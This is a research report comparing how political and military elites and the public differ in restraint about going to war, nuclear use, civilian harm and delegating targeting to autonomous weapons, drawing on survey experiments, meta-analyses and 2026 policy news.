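# Are Elites More Restrained Than the Public in War? Survey Evidence on Nuclear Weapons, Civilian Harm and Autonomous Weapons

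## Who the elites are and what counts as restraint

A small number of people in any government decide on war, and political scientists have long asked whether those people think about force differently from the citizens they act for. Researchers usually put the same survey questions about going to war, using nuclear weapons or killing civilians to both groups and compare the answers. The comparison now has a practical use, because it could help predict who would object if a government at war wanted software to choose what its forces attack. Somebody would have to order the change, a legislature might have to pay for it, officers would have to put it into practice, and citizens would eventually hear about it. Most of the relevant evidence comes from studies of older weapons and older rules, so it matters whom those studies asked and what they asked about.

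### Legislators, officials, officers and strategists

In this report, an elite is someone whose position gives them influence over decisions about war. Researchers disagree about who counts as an elite, and Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon, two political scientists who survey leaders, list this among the field's difficulties in *Experiments and Surveys on Political Elites* (2022). *How Responsive are Political Elites?*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), includes government officials at every level, down to municipal bureaucrats. This broad definition suits a study of how officials respond to citizens, but municipal bureaucrats have no say in military decisions, so findings based on them are weak evidence about elites and war.

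Legislators vote on military budgets and can write limits on weapons into law. Researchers have had unusual access to members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, tested how members judge whether a foreign state means its threats. Members differed a good deal, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience.

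Officials are the ministers, advisers and staff of the executive branch. Anton Peez, a political scientist in Frankfurt, ran an experiment on Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine with 253 US executive staffers. Few people in such a sample sign orders, but advisers can still influence decisions. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Tyler Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) examines 2,685 deliberations between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. A conflictual decision became more likely as hawks dominated the debate more, even after accounting for the president's own leanings.

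Senior officers plan operations and advise on them, and an order to hand targeting to software would go through them. Outside strategists, such as think-tank analysts, academics and former officials, have influence but no authority. They are also easier to recruit for surveys than serving generals, so the "experts" or "elites" in a study may be mostly outside strategists.

Serving troops and veterans of all ranks form a separate group. They have military training, and many have been in danger themselves, so they may well see a weapon differently from civilians. But most of them never had any influence over policy, so counting them as elites would mix up the effect of training with the effect of holding office. Serving troops also matter to restraint because they operate the weapons and can refuse to use them.

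### Whether to fight and how to fight

The ethics and law of war distinguish the rules on when a state may go to war (*jus ad bellum*) from the rules on conduct once the fighting has begun (*jus in bello*). Discussions of whether elites are more restrained often conflate the two. Hawkishness is readiness to start or escalate the use of force. Restraint, as used here, concerns conduct and means unwillingness to use a weapon or method of war even when it promises a military advantage.

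A person can support a war and still favour restraint in how it is fought, so a single scale from dove to hawk would misplace some people. A legislator might vote for air strikes on a neighbouring country's missile factories but insist that pilots turn back if workers' families are nearby. One of her constituents might have opposed the war from the start but, after the first funerals, want the air force to flatten whichever town the rockets came from.

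The condition "even when it promises a military advantage" is also needed because an officer might turn down a nuclear strike only because ordinary bombs would do the job as well. Researchers can't learn from that choice what limits the officer accepts. A useful scenario therefore has to make the objectionable option tempting.

The studies compared here cover three kinds of restraint: not using nuclear weapons, sparing civilians, and keeping a human in control of targeting. Scholars have proposed that a norm, the nuclear taboo, makes using nuclear weapons unthinkable whatever their military value, although much of the US public approves of nuclear strikes in some scenarios. The main principle in sparing civilians is noncombatant immunity, which forbids forces from deliberately attacking them. Harder judgements concern civilian deaths that a commander foresees but does not intend.

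These forms of restraint can conflict. Someone who cares above all about civilians might prefer a machine to a tired soldier if the machine made fewer mistakes. Someone else might think it wrong for software to decide who dies, however accurate it is. Both positions are restrained in one respect, and researchers who ask only about support for "AI weapons" cannot tell them apart.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in how much control they leave to people. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An example is a drone that a crew releases over a valley and that strikes any vehicle matching a stored profile. A decision-support system, which militaries already use in war, proposes or ranks targets and leaves the formal decision to a person. The legal difference is plain, but the practical difference depends on how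 long the person has, what else they can see, and whether their superiors expect occasional refusals. An officer who approves a list of eighty buildings in ten minutes is making the decision only formally. Militaries can therefore delegate targeting, which means moving the choice from people to software, without using autonomous weapons. The definition of an autonomous weapon is also disputed. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a US military that is putting AI into weapons while nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

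### How researchers put the question

People asked whether they would respect the laws of war mostly give socially acceptable answers. Researchers can learn more from a survey experiment, in which they give randomly chosen groups different versions of one scenario and compare the replies.

In a hypothetical survey experiment, 1,000 citizens read about a war in which software has located enemy rocket launchers near a border town. Half read that an officer must approve each strike, and the other half read that the software fires by itself. If 60% support the strikes with the officer and 45% without, removing the officer lowered support by 15 percentage points, which is the treatment effect. Because the versions are assigned at random, the two halves should be much alike in age, party and temperament, and the wording is the only systematic difference between them. The researchers can then run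 the same experiment on military officers or legislators to see whether their support falls by as much.

Elite samples make this harder because they are small. With about 250 people split evenly between two versions of a yes-or-no question, the margin of error on the treatment effect is roughly 12 percentage points, so a survey could easily miss a true effect of 8 points.

A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. In the same invented war, each respondent would see two planned strikes side by side and choose one. The strikes could differ in who approves them (an officer, a military lawyer or nobody), expected civilian deaths (none, 5 or 50), chance of success (50%, 70% or 90%) and weapon (missile or drone), which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 possible strikes. To measure the effect of human approval, the researcher would take the share of officer-approved strikes that respondents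 chose and subtract the same share for strikes that nobody approved. Because a computer sets every feature at random, differences in the other features average out. The researcher could also estimate trade-offs, such as how much chance of success respondents would give up to have an officer approve the strike.

Jost and Kertzer used a conjoint experiment in *Armies and Influence* (2024) to find out whom Americans believe when cabinet advisers contradict each other. Respondents deferred heavily to advisers with military credentials, even on non-military subjects. If that deference extends to decisions about weapons, Americans would listen to senior officers who publicly objected to handing targeting over to machines.

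Nobody dies in any of these experiments, so people may answer differently from how they would act in a real war. Ryan Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, tested part of this concern by repeating a range of survey experiments with more or less realistic set-ups. They found no evidence that presenting a situation as hypothetical substantively changed the results, while added detail about the context shrank the treatment effects. This is reassuring about wording, but it does not settle whether a person who refuses a strike in a questionnaire would also refuse it when a superior is waiting for an answer.

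### Three possible answers

Elites might be more restrained than the public because they know more about what weapons do, they may have to answer for the results, and officers learn the law of war in training. If so, elites are a safeguard, and the danger is that public anger will push them past limits they would otherwise keep. Handing their decisions to software would then remove that safeguard.

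Elites might also be more hawkish than the public. People who seek high office or a military career may be readier than others to use force, and those who work with force every day may come to see it as an ordinary tool. Limits on targeting software would then have to come from voters, courts, treaties, or legislators with little stake in the operation. This is compatible with the previous answer, since elites could be more willing to start wars but still show restraint in fighting them.

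The remaining possibility, that the two groups are much the same, has the broadest evidence behind it. Kertzer, in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), pooled 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tested on both elites and ordinary people. The effects on the two groups differed significantly in only 19 cases (11.7%). He also found that many of the gaps in foreign policy attitudes came from the make-up of the groups rather than from expertise. If elites and citizens of similar background think alike, then rank alone is not a safeguard, and it makes more sense to ask what rules bind the people in the chain of command and what happens to those who refuse orders.

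That evidence has limits. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed that elite and mass attitudes are closely correlated, but they were less sure that the two groups respond to experiments in the same way. If a treatment moves neither group, the two will look alike whatever their real differences, so Guntermann and Lenz call for more experiments with demonstrable effects before anyone draws that conclusion. They report that a study qualified if it ran the same randomised experiment on a general or convenience sample and on current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers or similar people. An average over such a mixed pool could hide a distinctive view among, say, generals. A group could also be strict about nuclear weapons and permissive about autonomous weapons, so one answer may not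 hold for every kind of restraint.

### Official commitments in late 2026

Governments have promised little about human control of autonomous weapons. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, they agreed to start work on rules for autonomous weapons. The agreement is to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not promise that the rules would be binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Before the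 meeting, Brazil and six other countries had proposed full negotiations, but they did not get them.

The United States and China have taken up the matter in separate talks with each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries in September, to meet by November. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention weapons or military decisions. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported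 that he rejected global rules the same day.

The military part comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who described it to CNBC a day later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives several versions in his words. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. In another, the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and in a third, no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. These versions differ greatly, since the widest reading has a person take part in choosing each target, while the narrowest only has a person start an operation in which software may pick every target. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a column for Bloomberg, Thorbecke (2026) called the military part the lowest bar for cooperation she could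 imagine, which seems fair on the narrowest reading.

Meanwhile, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in early December on guidance for setting up a new US command for autonomous warfare, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed it. The public statements from Shenzhen contain no guidance for an officer in such a command on who has to approve an individual target.

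## How a gap is measured and what can produce it

Suppose 50% of voters and 45% of military officers say they would bomb a bridge in a crowded town. If most officers are men, and men are more likely than women to support the strike, the officers may be much more restrained than the five-point gap suggests. The two percentages also don't show which group would change its mind faster if the expected deaths doubled. Kertzer, whose meta-analysis is the main evidence that elites and citizens are alike, uses a short equation to separate these issues.

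### The situation and the person

In Kertzer's model, a person's answer depends on the situation and on who is answering:

Y = a + B1·X + B2·Z + B3·X·Z

Y is the survey answer, such as support for an air strike on a scale from 0 to 100. X is a feature of the situation and Z is a feature of the person. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer studied one of each in *Shooting from the Hip*. They put people under time pressure and, in a separate survey, examined how analytically people think. People favoured retaliation when they reacted from the gut and leaned towards diplomacy when they thought carefully. If X is time pressure and Z is analytical thinking, B1 is the effect of time pressure on someone whose Z is zero, B2 is the effect of analytical thinking when there is no time pressure, and B3 is how much the effect of time pressure depends on analytical thinking. The constant a is the level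 of support when X and Z are both zero.

If the average Z of two groups differs by D, they have a trait gap of D. This produces an attitude gap of B2·D in the version of the scenario where X is 0, and of (B2 + B3)·D in the version where X is 1. The response gap is the difference between these two attitude gaps, B3·D.

B1 has dropped out, so if civilian deaths affect everyone equally, an experiment can show that they sharply reduce support for a strike without revealing any difference between elites and the public. A trait gap may also have no effect on attitudes. Officers know far more than voters about the range of a missile, but if that knowledge has no bearing on whether they would fire it at a barracks next to a school, it will not make the two groups' answers differ. Unless B3 is zero, there is no single attitude gap between elites and the public, because its size changes with the scenario.

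A hypothetical experiment shows how one kind of gap can exist without the other. Respondents read that a neighbouring state's army is massing at a border, and half also read that the army has begun shelling a city.

| | No shelling | Shelling | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public support for a strike | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Elite support for a strike | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Elite-public difference | 20 points | 20 points | 0 |

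If Z is 1 for elites and 0 for everyone else, then a = 40, B1 = 20, B2 = −20 and B3 = 0. These elites are much more reluctant to strike than the public, but the shelling raises support by 20 points in both groups, so there is a 20-point attitude gap and no response gap. A meta-analysis of treatment effects would classify the two groups as similar in this experiment. If elite support had risen only to 25%, B3 would have been −15 and the attitude gap would have widened from 20 points to 35.

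Evidence of one kind therefore can't settle a question about the other. For instance, the political scientist David Logan found a large attitude gap over nuclear weapons, but elites and citizens could still react identically to every change in the scenario.

In studies of restraint, a response gap can mislead readers who don't know each group's starting level of support. Suppose a higher expected civilian death toll cuts public support for a strike from 50% to 30%, while elite support starts at 10%. Elite support can fall by at most 10 points, so elites will seem less sensitive to civilian deaths than the public, even though 90% of them did not support the strike at the lower toll.

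### Office or make-up

Kertzer divides Z into two parts. One, θ, is whatever makes someone an elite, such as expertise or experience in office. The other, γ, is everything else about the person, including age, sex, education and party. If the effects are additive, an attitude gap is the sum of the part due to differences in θ and the part due to differences in γ. The part due to γ is called the composition effect.

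In the bridge example, suppose that 60% of men and 40% of women support the strike, whether or not they are in the military. Support will be 50% in a public that is half male, and 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 57% in an officer corps that is 85% male. The officers' support is seven points higher only because a smaller share of them are women.

Suppose instead that the survey finds 45% of officers support the strike. That is 5 points below the public, but 12 points below what the officers' make-up predicts. This would happen if 48% of male officers and 28% of female officers supported the strike, each 12 points below civilians of the same sex. The 5-point gap with the public is therefore less than half the gap between officers and civilians of the same sex.

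Whether the 5 or the 12 matters more depends on what one wants to know. If the question had been about handing target selection to software, the raw figure would be the better guide to how many officers would go along, because a government planning to do so would have to work with the officers it has, most of them men. The adjusted figure helps show whether something about being an officer produces the reluctance, and therefore whether the reluctance would outlast a change in recruitment. A gap that comes from the groups' composition, such as their age or sex, is still a real difference in opinion between them.

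Statistical adjustment can also mislead. Senior officers have usually been through staff college, so a researcher who controls for education may remove part of the effect of professional training that the study was meant to measure. Adjusting for too little is probably a more common error. People who choose a military career may have been readier to use force before they joined, and if a survey records only age, sex, education and party, researchers will wrongly attribute that earlier difference to military service.

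The best long-run evidence on composition comes from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank that has surveyed both the US public and "foreign policy leaders" since the 1970s. Kertzer matched 1,504 questions that both groups answered in twelve waves between 1975 and 2018. The respondents were 5,741 elites and 20,479 members of the public. He found that composition accounted for a quarter to a half of the gap in attitudes.

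Such ordinary facts about people explain enough of the gap that we should be wary of crediting elite opinion to inside knowledge, but they leave at least half of it unexplained. Some of the remainder may come from expertise or responsibility, and some from traits that the surveys did not record. Demographic differences in foreign policy opinion can also be deep. *Black and White Beyond the Water's Edge*, by Naima Green-Riley, Kertzer and colleagues, used 1,504 questions from the same period and found gaps between Black and White Americans that persisted after controlling for partisan polarisation. An elite with a different racial make-up from the country would differ from it in opinion for that reason alone.

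Kertzer also correlated elite and public opinion across the questions in each wave. According to Guntermann and Lenz, who checked his work, the raw correlation ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for demographics, it ranged from 0.76 in 1998 to 0.90 in 1986. Even a high correlation shows only whether the policies that are popular with one group are also popular with the other. If elite support had been 20 points lower than public support on every question, the correlation would have been 1. The quarter-to-half estimate is more informative about restraint, because restraint depends on the level of support.

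Guntermann and Lenz examined the same question using the control groups of Kertzer's experiments, whose respondents read the basic scenario without the added feature. Elite and public answers correlated at 0.87 without any demographic adjustment, and many of the topics lay outside foreign policy. Guntermann and Lenz note one exception relevant to war, a study by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) in which military officers and students made very different decisions about the same foreign policy problem.

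### What the paired experiments found

Kertzer's meta-analysis measures response gaps, the differences between a treatment's effect on elites and its effect on the public. It covers 162 treatment effects from 48 paired experiments in 26 studies. If news of a school beside the target cuts elite support for a strike by 25 points and public support by 15, the gap is 10 points, and the researcher has to decide whether chance could have produced it.

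With 162 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about eight would look significant even if elites and citizens were identical. Kertzer therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false alarms among the accepted results. The procedure ranks the results from smallest to largest p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. It compares each p-value with a threshold that rises along the list, here from about 0.0003 to 0.05. It then accepts the last result that falls below its threshold and all those ranked before it. Of the 39 differences that had passed the ordinary test, 19 remained significant. Elites and the public differed in the direction of the effect, as well as its size, in only three cases.

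The other 143 comparisons do not show that the groups responded identically. With 250 elites and 1,000 citizens, the margin of error on a response gap is about 14 percentage points. Surveying 10,000 citizens would reduce it only to about 12.5, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small elite sample. With 50 elites, the margin is about 28 points, so elites could react twice as strongly as the public to a moderately upsetting fact and the survey would probably miss it. A conjoint experiment, such as the one researchers ran with State Department personnel, gets more information from a small sample by having each person judge several pairs of options, although ten answers from one diplomat provide less information than one answer each from ten.

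Political science studies often have low statistical power, meaning a poor chance of detecting a real effect. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate by Arel-Bundock and colleagues that the average study in the field has 11% power. But when they excluded elite samples of 50 or fewer, the share of significant differences barely changed, so tiny samples alone do not explain Kertzer's result.

### Treatments that moved nobody

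Guntermann and Lenz checked the 162 effects against the original studies and dropped 23 that did not belong in the comparison. Twelve came from an experiment on newspaper opinion pieces. Its designers expected each piece to change opinions only on its own subject, and they measured opinions on other subjects as placebos. Since a placebo is not expected to move either group, including it inflates the number of cases in which elites and citizens respond alike. Another six were manipulation checks, which test whether respondents took in what they had read.

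Dropping these effects hardly mattered, since 16 of the remaining 139 (12%) still differed significantly. The share rose when Guntermann and Lenz averaged effects from the same study that had very similar treatments and outcomes. That left 90 estimates, of which 21 (23%) differed significantly. The number of significant differences rose even though there were fewer estimates to test, which suggests that noise had been hiding some real differences. The average size of the differences stayed about the same when Guntermann and Lenz weighted each estimate by its precision, partly because a few very precise studies with differences near zero dominate that average.

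They conclude that Kertzer's finding survives these tests, and 23% is still a minority. They worry more that so few of the treatments worked. Only 28 had a statistically significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites, at most a third of the total by any count. When both elites and the public skim past the sentence that researchers changed, the comparison counts as a similarity.

The share of comparisons that differ rises steeply once these cases are out of the way:

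| Comparisons | Share that differ |
|---|---|
| Kertzer's original 162 | 12% |
| After exclusions and pooling | 23% |
| Treatment moved the public (28) | 43% |
| Treatment moved elites (30) | 63% |
| Treatment moved neither group | 7% |

The 63% is probably too high, because selecting results that reached significance in a small sample tends to pick out effects that chance has inflated. Suppose a change in the scenario moves elites and citizens by exactly 10 points each, and researchers test it on 50 elites and 1,000 citizens. The elite result will be significant only if chance pushes it to about 28 points or more. Roughly a quarter of these significant results would also differ significantly from the public's, before any correction for multiple tests, even though no gap exists. The 43% is less affected because public samples are usually much larger, but it rests on 28 treatments, and Guntermann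 and Lenz warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few.

Many of the experiments also tested psychological biases that earlier research had already found in both leaders and ordinary people. When Guntermann and Lenz left those experiments out, the share of effects that differed rose from 23% to 30%. Researchers had reported a manipulation check for only 13 of the effects, and six of those differed.

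The 12% figure is therefore a poor guide to scenarios that hold readers' attention, as most scenarios that matter for restraint do. A respondent is unlikely to skim past the information that a nuclear strike would save 20,000 soldiers or that a missile will hit a hospital. None of this establishes that elites respond differently from other people.

*Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a paired experiment from 2018. The researchers asked 588 US foreign policy elites and 1,000 members of the public whether the United States should send its military to push out an army that had invaded another country. Half of each group read that NATO supported the operation, and the other half read that NATO opposed it. NATO's endorsement raised public support by 19 points. Elites were less supportive than the public when NATO opposed the intervention, but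 the two groups were equally supportive when NATO endorsed it.

The endorsement closed the gap between elites and the public in this sample, so it must have moved the elites somewhat more. Kertzer and colleagues correctly report that the two effects did not differ significantly, but with these sample sizes the margin of error on the difference between the effects is around 10 points. The experiment supports the view that the groups respond alike, but it is also compatible with elites giving noticeably more weight to what allies think.

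The same respondents estimated how many Americans would support the intervention, and the elites did badly. Their estimates implied that NATO's endorsement would add 4 points to public support. They underestimated support for the endorsed intervention by 43 points, while the public underestimated it by 28. Across 24 survey questions from 2004 to 2024, elites' estimates of public opinion barely correlated with actual opinion (0.06), mostly because elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. Comparing the two groups' own opinions cannot reveal this gap between perceived and actual public opinion, which could affect how officials behave. For example, an official who privately objects to a weapon may keep quiet in the mistaken belief that voters want it.

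Other researchers have begun to test the similarity claim in other settings. Peez separated baseline attitudes from decision-making in the experiment on Russia's invasion of Ukraine to check whether composition explains the gaps in each. Bram, at the University of Texas, Dallas, compared local politicians, state legislators and members of the public in five experiments on domestic politics. All the groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance. Willingness was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening. If restraint in war follows the same pattern, a person's outlook and circumstances would predict it better than whether they hold office.

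### Who answers an elite survey

All these comparisons depend on who takes part. For the NATO experiment, Kertzer and colleagues emailed 6,335 people, and 588 of them, about 9%, took part. Almost half of the invitations went to think-tank experts, academics and journalists, and fewer than one in ten went to executive-branch officials. The researchers recruited the group they label "Congress" from a list of 1,575 congressional aides, including chiefs of staff, legislative assistants and committee staff.

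Researchers can correct a public sample by comparing it with the census. In this case the polling firm YouGov interviewed 1,153 people, selected 1,000 who resembled the adult population on traits such as age, sex, race and education, and weighted the results. There is no census of the foreign policy establishment, as Kertzer and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody can check whether an elite sample represents it. They found instead that their main results held for each type of elite. That check is useful, but it can't detect a bias common to all the types, which could arise if hawks in every profession tended to ignore emails from academics.

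A small bias of that kind can create a large gap. Suppose exactly half of a country's senior officers would support a nuclear strike in some scenario, the same share as in the public. If 8% of the supporters and 12% of the opponents answer the survey, the overall response rate is 10%, and the survey will show 40% support among officers. The apparent 10-point gap comes entirely from who replied. A larger survey with the same response rates would have a smaller margin of error but the same bias.

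This problem affects response gaps less than attitude gaps. Random assignment makes the estimated treatment effect valid for the people who take part, even if they are unrepresentative, but the estimate may still be wrong for everyone else. For example, if the officers who answer surveys are unusually interested in the law of war, a sentence about legality will influence them more than it would influence their colleagues.

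*So You Want to Survey a State Legislator?* (Morgan, Roman and colleagues, 2023) shows how hard it is to get politicians to answer a survey, even under very favourable conditions. The researchers had to collect demographic facts about the 120 members of New Jersey's legislature. The questionnaire took less than five minutes and contained nothing political. It was also required by a law that 109 of the members had voted for, whereas surveys about killing civilians have no such legal backing. Two rounds of email produced a response rate of 24%, and telephoning members' offices raised it to 55%.

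Women were much more likely to respond than men (71% against 47%), so they made up 44% of the respondents but only 34% of the legislature. If women and men differed as much as in the bridge example, this would lower the estimate of legislators' support for the strike by about 2 points. Weighting by sex would fix that because the share of women in the legislature is known, but the share of hawks is not, so weighting couldn't correct for having too many or too few of them among the respondents.

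The telephone calls also confirmed that members seldom looked at their official email and that staff controlled access to them. Morgan and colleagues offered to send the survey link to the staff member who answered, who could help get it completed. Who fills in the form matters much more for a question about nuclear weapons than for one about a legislator's age. If 30% of legislators and 50% of their aides would support a strike, and aides complete a quarter of the forms, measured support will be 35%. If aides think like the wider public, a true gap of 20 points between legislators and citizens will shrink to 15, and any response gap will shrink in the same proportion.

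Guntermann and Lenz looked for signs that aides were filling in surveys meant for elites by examining the 52 comparisons in which researchers had surveyed the elites in person and so could be surer who was answering. Elites and the public differed in 19% of these, slightly less often than in the full pooled set, so aides' answers are unlikely to account for much of the similarity Kertzer found.

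## Deciding to go to war

In surveys of both groups, American elites are more willing than the public to fight for some countries and under some conditions, and less willing in other cases. Their answers also depend more on the circumstances than the public's do. Critics of American foreign policy sometimes call its officials, think-tank experts and commentators "the Blob", and accuse them of groupthink and a bias towards involvement abroad. The surveys only partly support this view, which implies that elites should be readier than the public to use force. Few of these surveys include military officers, so the evidence on officers comes mostly from other research.

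### Seven reasons to send troops

Busby, Kafura and colleagues (2020), in *Multilateralism and the Use of Force*, asked 484 US foreign policy elites in 2016 and 1,000 members of the public in 2017 whether they would favour using US troops in seven situations. Half of each group read about using troops "unilaterally", and the other half read about a mission authorised by the UN Security Council. The table gives the percentage in favour.

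| Reason for using troops | Elites, alone | Public, alone | Elites, with UN | Public, with UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea invades South Korea | 78 | 68 | 88 | 69 |
| Stop a genocide | 72 | 69 | 88 | 80 |
| Israel's neighbours attack it | 55 | 59 | 67 | 66 |
| Stop Iran getting nuclear weapons | 36 | 64 | 55 | 66 |
| Fight Islamic extremists in Iraq and Syria | 47 | 58 | 68 | 65 |
| Ensure the oil supply | 28 | 36 | 32 | 40 |
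| Deal with humanitarian crises | 63 | 65 | 83 | 74 |
| Average | 54 | 60 | 69 | 66 |

When the United States would act alone, elites were on average 6 points less willing to fight than the public. The margin of error on each gap is about 8 points, so only three of the seven gaps are clearly larger than chance could produce. Elites were more willing to defend South Korea, and less willing to fight extremists in Iraq and Syria or to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb.

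The gap on Iran, at 28 points, is by far the largest. Only 17% of the elites were Republicans, but party doesn't explain the gap, because elites were much less hawkish than ordinary supporters of their own party. Among Republicans, 56% of elites and 83% of the public would have used troops alone against Iran's nuclear programme. Among Democrats, the figures were 20% and 51%.

UN authorisation raised average support for using force by 15 points among elites and by 6 among the public. It had the largest effect on current and former foreign policy officials from the executive branch, whose average support rose from 51% to 75%, and from 34% to 70% on Iran. Of the three groups, these officials were the least willing to use force without UN authorisation and the most willing with it.

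UN approval changed fewer minds among the public than among elites. This might surprise readers of *The Foreign Policy Disconnect* (2006), in which Benjamin Page and Marshall Bouton used Chicago Council polls to argue that most Americans prefer international cooperation to acting alone, though the public may well have that preference. Busby and colleagues consider three reasons why approval might matter: it could make a war seem legitimate, mean that other countries will share the burden, or serve as a second opinion on whether the war is wise. Elites know more about foreign affairs and should need a second opinion less, so Busby and colleagues think legitimacy or burden-sharing more likely explains the elites' stronger response.

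That inference may be too quick. China and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution, so a reader who knows this learns from the authorisation that neither opposed the war enough to block it. In a war over South Korea or Iran, that is valuable information about the risk of escalation, and elites are more likely to recognise it.

Inattention doesn't explain the public's weaker response. About 90% of elites could say afterwards whether the scenarios had been unilateral or UN-authorised, compared with 75% and 68% of the public in the two versions. But Busby and colleagues excluded everyone who got this wrong, and the result also held when they included those respondents. The result is also compatible with the 2018 NATO experiment, which was too imprecise to rule out a difference as large as the 9 points found here.

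Public support for a war in the abstract is weak evidence that the public would support an actual one. In 2026 the United States went to war with Iran. *Majority of Americans Say Congress' Approval Needed for US Strikes in Iran* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2026) reports a poll that began the day before the first strikes, in which 49% supported air strikes on nuclear facilities and 39% supported using troops to destroy them. Both figures are lower than the 64% in 2017, but the questions differ, so the fall is not a clean measure of change. *7 in 10 Americans Say Iran War Not Worth Fighting* (Smeltz and El Baz, 2026) found that by July, 68% thought the war's costs had outweighed its benefits.

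### Taiwan

Opinion on defending Taiwan is better evidence for the view that elites are hawks. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2021) surveyed more than 900 opinion leaders in 2020 and found that majorities in every party supported using US troops to defend the island from a Chinese invasion. Zheng's *Most US opinion leaders back military defence of Taiwan if China invades* puts support at 85% among Republican leaders, 63% among Democrats and 58% among independents. Only 41% of the public agreed.

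By 2024, leaders and the public both opposed sending US troops to Taiwan. In *Republican Foreign Policy Experts Signal Strong Support for Taiwan*, Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues found that leaders of all parties were opposed. Taiwan News reported that 36% of the public was in favour.

Some of the change may come from the wording, since sending troops to the island is narrower than using troops to defend it. When the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked the public in 2024 about using US troops if China invaded Taiwan, 43% were in favour, 7 points more than for sending troops to the island. A difference of that size would not move leaders from 85% in favour to mostly opposed. Either leaders are much more sensitive than the public to where the troops would go, or many of them changed their minds, or the 471 leaders who answered in 2024 differed from those who answered in 2020.

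In 2024, most leaders were still willing to risk war with China. Majorities of Republican (63%), Democratic (58%) and independent (56%) leaders supported using the US Navy to break a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, even if this might trigger a direct conflict, compared with 37% of the public. Public support for sending troops to Taiwan was nearly the same, but leaders rejected that option. Leaders may have thought that ships could break a blockade but that soldiers on the island would be cut off.

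Public opinion has since moved towards the leaders' position. In 2025, 47% of Americans supported using the Navy against a blockade and 43% supported sending troops (Taipei Times, 2025). If leaders' views have not changed, the gap over the blockade has roughly halved.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, asked "thought leaders" and the public how much risk the United States should take to defend various partners, on a scale from 1 to 10. The leaders' average was higher than the public's for Taiwan (7.93 against 6.69), South Korea (8.60 against 6.92), Australia (8.71 against 6.38) and Japan (8.86 against 6.88). The two groups were almost level for an unnamed partner in the South China Sea (7.12 against 6.97). The leaders were therefore more willing than the public to take risks for particular countries, most of them treaty allies, but not in every dispute with China. "Risk" is a vaguer term than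 "troops", and some respondents may have been thinking of sanctions or arms sales.

All these surveys define leaders broadly. Respondents to the *2024 Opinion Leaders Survey*, by Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, included employees of religious institutions, labour unions and businesses, as well as Congress and executive agencies. The figures therefore describe opinion around decision-makers better than the views of decision-makers themselves.

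### Which country to strike

*Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* (Scholten and Zhirkov, 2025) reports identical conjoint experiments on 985 US citizens from an online panel and 147 State Department employees recruited through LinkedIn advertisements. Each respondent saw six pairs of hypothetical countries and had to choose the country in each pair against which military action would be more justified.

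The countries varied in six ways: the reason for action (terrorist funding, human rights violations or a nuclear programme), political regime, dominant religion, whether the country was a US ally, its military strength and its trade with the United States. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed the chance that respondents would pick a country as the target.

| Feature of the target | Citizens | State Department staff |
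|---|---|---|
| Democracy rather than autocracy | −3.25 | −15.94 |
| US ally rather than not | −5.89 | −21.40 |
| High rather than low trade | −0.62 | −7.62 |
| Strong rather than weak military | +4.06 | −2.07 |
| Christian rather than Muslim | −0.83 | −0.68 |

Citizens picked democracies as targets about 48% of the time and autocracies about 52%. Among State Department staff, the split was roughly 42% to 58%. Three of the staff's preferences were much stronger than the public's, and the differences between the samples were jointly significant. Citizens were somewhat more willing to strike a country with a strong military, while the staff showed no significant preference either way. Scholten and Zhirkov do not explain the citizens' preference.

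The experts were more selective than the public about whom to attack. This fits the elites' stronger response to UN approval and their distinction between ships and soldiers in the Taiwan survey. The design cannot show which group is more hawkish overall, because respondents had to choose one country from each pair even if they opposed attacking either.

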